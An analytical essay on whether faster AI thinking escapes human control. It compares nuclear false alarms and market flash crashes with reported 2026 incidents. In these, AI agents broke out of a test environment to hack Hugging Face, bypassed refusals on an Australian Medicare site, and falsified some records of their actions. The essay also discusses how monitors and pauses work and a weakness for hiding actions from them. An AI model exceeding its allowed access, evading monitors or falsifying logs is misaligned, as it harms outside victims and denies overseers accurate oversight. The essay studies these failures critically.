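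Faster thinking can increase the harm from many short, separate acts almost in proportion to the speed, but a harm that requires one long chain of slow steps stays slow.

### Why the world looks dim and slow to a fast machine

Faster thinking doesn't by itself give a machine faster senses. Sandberg notes that a fast sensor gets a dim and noisy picture of the world. Light arrives in particles called photons, so a sensor that takes readings more often catches fewer photons in each. If one dot of a camera image collects 1,000 photons per reading, random variation causes an error of about 3%. At 30 times as many readings a second, each collects about 33 photons and the error is about 17%. At 10,000 times as many, most readings collect no light at all. Brighter light would help, but the machine can't always control its lighting.

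Moving things and sending messages are slow as well. Sandberg points out that in many physical systems the response time grows with size, so a fast controller works best with small devices close by. Its messages can't go much faster than they do now, because light in an optical fibre already travels at about 70% of its speed in empty space. A message from London to New York and its reply take at least 53 milliseconds by fibre, which would feel like nearly 15 hours to someone who thinks a million times faster than a person.

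A sensible decision also has to wait for evidence that it is needed. Sandberg expects the arrival of information, more than computing speed, to set the pace of decisions in a world of fast machines. A machine can decide before the evidence arrives, but it will be wrong more often. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur war. Sandberg gives this as an example of trading programs misreading the news in a market where whoever stops to double-check is too late.

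### What intelligence runs short of

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei considered how much fast machines could do for people. He imagined millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asked what would limit a society with plenty of intelligence, the way a shortage of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots.

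He listed five things that can hold a fast thinker back. The outside world moves at its own speed. The necessary data may not exist, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose limits such as laws and rules for clinical trials. The laws of physics restrict what any machine can do.

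Chaos also limits how far ahead a fast thinker can predict. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend a useful forecast by only 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Thinking faster about the same measurements would not extend the forecast at all once the computers had finished their calculations.

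Amodei expected machines to find ways round some of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on animals. A machine can do this without a body by operating laboratory robots or telling people which experiments to run. He predicted that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. His best evidence is the history of CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. On his account, they lacked the idea, which smarter or more numerous researchers might have had much earlier.

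Even so, Amodei was very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and some of them fail. He assumed millions of brilliant minds, each working up to 100 times faster than a person, but predicted that they would speed biology up only about tenfold. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain from thinking 100 times faster means that about 9% of the time biology now takes is unavoidable waiting. Amodei called his predictions guesses, and he sells the technology they are about.

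A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is true, but Amodei already assumes in his forecast that machines will get round some of them, so the disagreement is about how long this takes.

Good planning can save a lot of time on experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 substances has a useful effect and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take nearly ten years on average. If a single test can try a mixture of half the remaining substances, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With enough equipment to test all 1,000 at once, finding the answer takes a week. More thinking can't shorten that week, though it might make the test unnecessary if existing data pointed to the answer.

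A person thinking at ordinary speed could also have come up with the idea of testing mixtures. The better plan cuts the time from ten years to ten weeks, and more equipment cuts it from ten weeks to one. Faster thinking would matter only if working out the next test took long compared with running it.

Amodei's limits are also less reassuring for a machine with bad aims. He wrote that an aligned AI, one whose aims fit people's, would not want to break laws or hurt anyone to get results faster, and he treated unaligned AI as a separate subject. A careful drug company waits for volunteers to consent and regulators to approve, but somebody who doesn't care about consent or approval can skip both waits. Legal limits therefore slow an unaligned AI less than an aligned one, unless somebody enforces them.

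### Intelligence and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who worry about superintelligence should concentrate on keeping machines' capability from turning into power. They accept that machines are likely to become ever more capable, but they distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They attribute people's power to better knowledge and tools rather than to biology, much as Chollet credits culture. A machine's power likewise depends on what it can use.

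Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve through a similar loop, in which better technology allows more practice, which in turn improves the technology. AlphaZero took a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and developers could add more driving only gradually. They expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is a poor substitute for real-world practice.

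They grant that people are slow, and that this is why machines beat them so thoroughly at chess. But they say slowness doesn't matter in most areas, which don't require fast reactions or long calculations at high speed. Where a job does require them, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

The reactor is a good example because engineers know in advance what can go wrong and nobody is competing to run it faster. It is less useful for judging a machine that chooses its own methods, or a contest with an opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although Drexler thought a lag of one day could be fatal there.

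In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the AI systems, so a machine can't remove them by improving its own design. The words "and should be" make this partly a recommendation. Limits that people impose last only as long as people keep them in place, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe how they can fail. If a person has to approve every action, they write, that person tends to approve them without checking, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, alarms and strict limits on what each system can access.

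They also argue that people adopt inventions slowly. Factories had electric motors for decades before owners rearranged the buildings to use them well. In an email debate with Robin Hanson, Hal Finney expected laboratories to produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, and Hanson replied that this had been true for a long time. Slow adoption delays most benefits, since a new medicine helps nobody until doctors prescribe it. It delays many harms much less, because a thief can use a new invention against people who haven't adopted it.

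An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say but argues that they only touch on the risks of scale. AI lets people do things at greater volume and speed than ever before. This fits the embezzler who plans 10,000 thefts in a day, since an ordinary thief could manage any one of them but not all 10,000.

### Software, mathematics and biology

If the outside world limits fast thinkers, machines should speed up some kinds of work much more than others. Writing software ought to be among the easiest to speed up, because the product is text and a computer can test much of it immediately.

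*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a shared program. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted an AI tool, and kept improving as they used it. Output per developer came close to double only in the tenth month.

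By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The leading models write some 20 to 25 times as fast as people speak, yet the company's output only doubled. If AI had made writing code instantaneous and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law would mean that the other work took half of the original time. This estimate is rough, because the new pull requests were also larger than the old ones and developers needed months to learn the tools. The size of AI's effect is also uncertain because its use wasn't randomly assigned. The company was an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limit on how much developers could use, and He and colleagues suggest treating the gain as an upper bound.

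Some of the remaining delay was human review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automatic reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The company thus reduced this delay by doing less of the checking by hand. He and colleagues found no rise during the study in the rate at which developers had to undo or fix changes, though those figures would not include faults that nobody had noticed.

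Much of the AI work in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, also goes unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Project owners can read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures overstate how much went unread. Still, they weaken the case for any plan that relies on people to slow machines down by checking their work, because people in a hurry can skip a review, unlike the time a cell takes to grow.

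Mathematics needs even less from the outside world. GPT-6 Astra solved its Erdős problems within hours or days, and the proof-checking program Lean checked the proofs. Without such a program, the work can go only as fast as people can check it. OpenAI published 372 groups of mathematical results in October 2026, and one referee who spent two weeks on each would need about 14 years to check them all. But mathematics is a poor guide to danger, because an unchecked proof normally harms nobody.

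Biology is one of the fields where the outside world would slow a fast thinker most. Amodei writes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies of people years or decades. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, but by Amodei's count, approval of the mRNA vaccines took nine months. A machine that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened those nine months by less than 1%.

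The example understates how much thought matters, because years of earlier research made the two-day design possible, and scientists kept thinking throughout the trials. Amodei also argues that approval could have taken about two months. If he is right, much of the delay came from procedures that people could have changed, as the software company changed its reviews. The rest came from giving people the vaccine and waiting to see whether they fell ill.

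### Which harms have to wait

Harms that happen entirely inside computers have the fewest bottlenecks. A machine that breaks into networks or steals money acts through equipment that is also fast. It can often tell almost immediately whether an attempt has worked, and it can make many at once. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they didn't have to build a factory or wait for a delivery. The honest bookkeeper's double payments are also this kind of harm, if the bank lets them through without checking them.

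Making something new and dangerous in the physical world involves much more waiting. A new kind of weapon requires materials, equipment and tests, and many of the tests have to be done one after another. Suppliers, neighbours and inspectors also get a chance to notice the work. Kelly's argument is strongest for this kind of harm, and it is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine conquers the world a few days after it starts thinking. The argument is weaker if the machine can take over existing equipment, such as a power station, because it would not have to spend years building it.

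A machine can also get people to do things for it. Each helper works at human speed, so a plan that needs one person to do a month's work still takes a month. But a fast machine can direct thousands of people at once and prepare each message carefully while it waits for replies. A fraud that depends on winning people's trust over several weeks would still take several weeks, but it may have far more victims.

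Delays in the outside world protect people from an attacker who has to build something, but they also slow repairs, which can leave people exposed to an attacker who only has to break something. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. A machine that found a fault in such an old system might exploit it in seconds, while replacing the system could take years. Defenders could use a fast machine to write the correction, but they would still have to test and install it.

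## Whether slower people have kept control of faster machines

People have relied on fast machines to warn of missiles, to trade shares and, more recently, to do AI research. These fields have had enough failures to test Wiener's prediction that people would often understand a fast machine too late to prevent the damage. The most important facts about each failure are how long the machine took, how long people took to notice and act, and what ended the episode. It also helps to ask whether a slower machine with the same fault would have done less harm.

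### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and screens there showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that these had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then, fighters had taken off and the president's emergency command plane had left without him.

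On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again found no missiles on the sensors. The warning computers regularly sent out test messages giving the number of missiles as zero, and a faulty 46-cent chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The fault came back three days later, and the officers caught it again.

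The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He couldn't be certain until the missiles didn't arrive. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm an attack, so a different report from him wouldn't necessarily have led to war.

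None of these computers was thinking fast in any meaningful sense, and each would have given the same wrong answer if it had run more slowly. People had to check the warnings quickly because missiles travel fast. A six-minute check can expose a false alarm in time if an attack takes thirty minutes to arrive, but not if it takes five.

People therefore kept control in all three cases, though three successes are weak evidence. If people had a 63% chance of failing each time, they would still get through all three alarms about one time in twenty. The record is also biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

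### The dispute over launching on warning

In the 1980s, people argued about whether launch on warning would leave anyone enough time to check the warning. Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first enemy warheads land. A missile in a silo is unlikely to survive a direct hit, so a government that waits may lose it. The physicist Richard Garwin argued around 1980 that being able to launch on warning would protect the American deterrent more cheaply than building new missiles that could survive an attack.

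Critics objected that people had too little time to make the decision. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about ten minutes, and officers would need several of those minutes to detect it, check the warning, reach the president and pass on the order. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

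The computer scientist Alan Borning argued against relying on computers in this way in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), because nobody could be confident that they were reliable enough. Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the US defense secretary in 1984. He argued that a launch on warning would have to be so fast that computers would in effect make a decision the Constitution reserves for people. The courts dismissed his case without deciding whether he was right.

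David Parnas, a software engineer, raised a similar objection to Reagan's planned missile defence when he resigned from an advisory panel in 1985. He argued that nobody could test the software in a real war and that a battle would be too short for anyone to correct the program while it ran.

The critics were right that a president's approval means little if he has no time to check what he is approving. But a fixed rule can also serve as a check. A rule that forbade any launch until satellites and radar agreed would also have prevented a launch in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Petrov's advantage over such a rule was that he could apply general knowledge, such as that a first strike would probably be large, to a situation the designers had not foreseen. Such knowledge also helps when the sensors are working properly. In January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket off Norway, and the warning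 reached President Yeltsin, but it was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights.

Governments can also give themselves more time to decide. A country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike can wait an hour and still retaliate. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. As the journalist David Hoffman explains in *The Dead Hand* (2009), this gave the leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

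### Fifteen seconds and forty-five minutes

People have let machines trade on the stock market without asking permission first. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

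According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, fast trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly passed them back and forth. This raised the volume of trading, so the selling program sold faster. In about 15 seconds, the fast programs traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell 1.7%.

No person could have noticed, understood and stopped this in 15 seconds. An automatic brake at the exchange stopped it by halting trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. But many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, some to a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

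The same firm had run a selling program of similar size earlier that year, using human traders and several programs that accounted for price and time. It then needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. In May it took 20 minutes, about 15 times as fast. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of speed, but the May program also ignored price, and worry about Greek government debt had already made buyers nervous. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2011), who studied the trading records, concluded that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse.

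Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost control of its automated trading system for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had forgotten to copy new software to one of its eight servers, and when the market opened, a disused function on that server began sending orders without tracking whether customers' orders had already been filled. It made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, while processing just 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

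The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the fault, beginning 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but could not identify the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there too.

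At a hundredth of the speed, the same faulty program would have lost about $5 million in those 45 minutes, so speed made the damage far worse. But the fault was there before the speed mattered, and a working alarm would have given Knight almost an hour and a half to fix it. People can react late if the harm can be undone, but the exchanges cancelled only a few of Knight's trades, because after 2010 regulators had restricted cancellations to extreme price changes.

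Some market events are over before anyone can intervene. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day. In each, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in trouble.

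Johnson and colleagues explained these events with a model of many trading programs choosing among a few strategies. In Sandberg's summary, when traders outnumber strategies and have too little time to process information, large groups of programs do the same thing at once. Other researchers blamed a type of order, allowed by American market rules, that takes the shares on offer at one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. On either account, people had no control while prices moved, but most of these events ended before they could noticeably harm the wider economy.

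### Nine days in July

Trading programs follow fairly simple instructions. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, planned their own actions. They were taking a test of their skill at hacking, in which OpenAI had meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates, all in 2026:

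| Date | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A first alert; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | A second alert; OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | The tests resume | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | 3 before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 13 July | The break-in ends | 2 after |
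| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intruder | 5 after |
| 19 July | A third alert, about activity inside OpenAI | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 9 after |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that the intruder was its own software.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the days up to 13 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the attack then wound down. The investigators don't know why those runs ended.

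Hugging Face was quicker than OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, it reported detecting and responding to the intrusion earlier that week, after the intruder had spread through its systems over the weekend. An AI system that sorts security signals raised the alarm. Hugging Face then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It closed the security holes, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

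Even in this defence, Hugging Face faced an obstacle that the attackers did not. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters, which are meant to slow attackers down, blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. This slowed the defenders, who had to switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

### Eighty-four days to an email

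In June 2026, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine and got into non-public files on an Australian website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had repeatedly refused the agent access but the agent had found a way around the refusals, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

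Nobody stopped the agent at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent reached the site on 18 June and that OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. Government documents released in November show that OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so OpenAI took up to 55 days to find out what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the agency.

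The Australians were slow too. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the message for about 36 hours. The agency told the national cyber security centre five days after the email arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI has since found more cases by reviewing its models' past activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

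### Fast thought or weak monitoring?

In the Medicare case, the agent's speed explains almost none of the delay. An agent that took a week to do the same work would still have finished long before August. The 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email depended entirely on people and their procedures. Tom's Hardware notes that, for security reasons, OpenAI puts incidents affecting outsiders on what it calls a "Slow Track" for publication.

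The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to judge. The agents did most of the damage in about 44 hours, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that they were responsible. If they had worked ten times more slowly, the same attack would have taken about 18 days, and OpenAI would have found out halfway through. Speed therefore mattered if a slower attack would have been as easy to notice, but it might not have been, since an intruder who does less each hour sets off fewer alarms.

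But OpenAI had its first alert two weeks before the break-in. The staff who investigated found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but still advised that the test could continue. They acted after the second alert, but OpenAI says its incident leaders did not grasp how much the communication between agents mattered. Like Michie and Johnston's supervisors, OpenAI's staff had time to stop the machines but didn't know whether they should.

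A few people working in shifts could also have skimmed the messages, since over 70,000 in a little more than five days is about nine a minute. Understanding them was much harder. METR's investigators had over a thousand very long records of what individual agents had thought and done. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing, but still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

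The number of agents probably mattered more than the speed of any one of them. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and those that found each other shared discoveries and divided up the work. In Bostrom's terms, that is a collective advantage. Events came quickly because so many agents were acting at once, and a security team would have had the same problem with 700 human hackers.

The agents' ability also mattered, since they found previously unknown weaknesses. This may be why researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A better alarm helps with a fast agent, but may not if the agent knows how to avoid setting it off.

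### Automatic brakes

A trading pause ended the market plunge of May 2010, which persuaded American regulators to introduce more. Since 2013, exchanges have paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. They also halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. Those halts gave people time to think, although the Covid pandemic had much more to do with that month's fall than fast programs did.

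Pausing trading can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds, so pausing trading in some of those shares made it harder for traders to tell what the funds were worth.

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the government abandoned it that week. Many observers thought the circuit breaker had helped cause the falls it was supposed to stop, because traders hurried to sell before it stopped trading.

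A market brake is simple in one respect, because it responds to a price, which is a single number that everyone can see. OpenAI now monitors AI agents with other AI models that read an agent's written reasoning and actions and raise an alarm if it seems to be deceiving people or escaping its limits. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If that is right, people could have stopped these agents without slowing them down.

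OpenAI was judging its own system, and knew what the system had to look for. METR found that some agents had researched how to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7% of the records it examined contained small falsifications. OpenAI says none of the falsifications it found changed the logs its monitors see. However, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, announced on 22 October that they had found a weakness agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

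False alarms limit how well any system for stopping a machine can work. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in every thousand, a million runs would produce 1,000 false alarms, and checking each for half an hour would take staff 500 hours. Between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD had 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way, about two a week. People who get used to false alarms may take too long over a real one, or dismiss it, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

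### Rules set in advance

People can respond to a fast emergency by following a rule they thought through beforehand. Sandberg makes this point about a machine takeover that leaves too little time for careful deliberation but enough for some response. People could still take actions that they had planned earlier and could start at once.

OpenAI has adopted such a rule. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

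The change in the default is more important than the exact times. On 27 June, the test went on because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, whereas under the new rule it would stop unless somebody showed that it was safe to continue. Nuclear launch procedures have a similar default, since an officer in doubt doesn't fire.

The two half-hours add up to one hour, which is much better than nine days. But an hour would still be too long if agents could carry out the same 44-hour attack 44 times faster, because they would finish just as the hour ended. The servers they attacked might not respond quickly enough to allow that. Even so, as machines get faster, time limits for people have to get shorter, or another machine has to make the first decision. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models.

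### Slowing down and pausing

Slowing a machine helps people keep control only if the delay is long enough for them to do something useful with it. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second. This prevents some fast traders from exploiting others, but a person would need a delay thousands of times longer even to notice the order.

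OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were that long. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training for two weeks after the break-in, and that its largest planned training runs were still on hold when it announced this on 18 August. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has been very costly and has delayed its research.

The August pause didn't prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. This time it reacted much faster. The Press Trust of India dates the escape to 20 September, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, which it says was 11 days after the pause began. By those dates, the pause began on about the day of the escape, whereas in July OpenAI needed nine days just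 to find out what had happened.

OpenAI used an 11-day pause in training to let teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown faults in widely used software, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training with internet access blocked.

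This is a good use of a pause, because fast agents searched for faults while training was stopped on the models they might have helped to train. The faults existed before the pause, so without it OpenAI would have been training more capable models in an environment that its existing ones could already escape. But a company that pauses by choice also decides when it has learned enough, and the longer it waits, the more reason it has to decide that it has. In 1979, the officers at NORAD could check the warning against radars that didn't depend on the faulty computer. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is outside review, and when METR and Redwood reported in October on the weaknesses they had found, they had not yet verified that OpenAI had fixed them.
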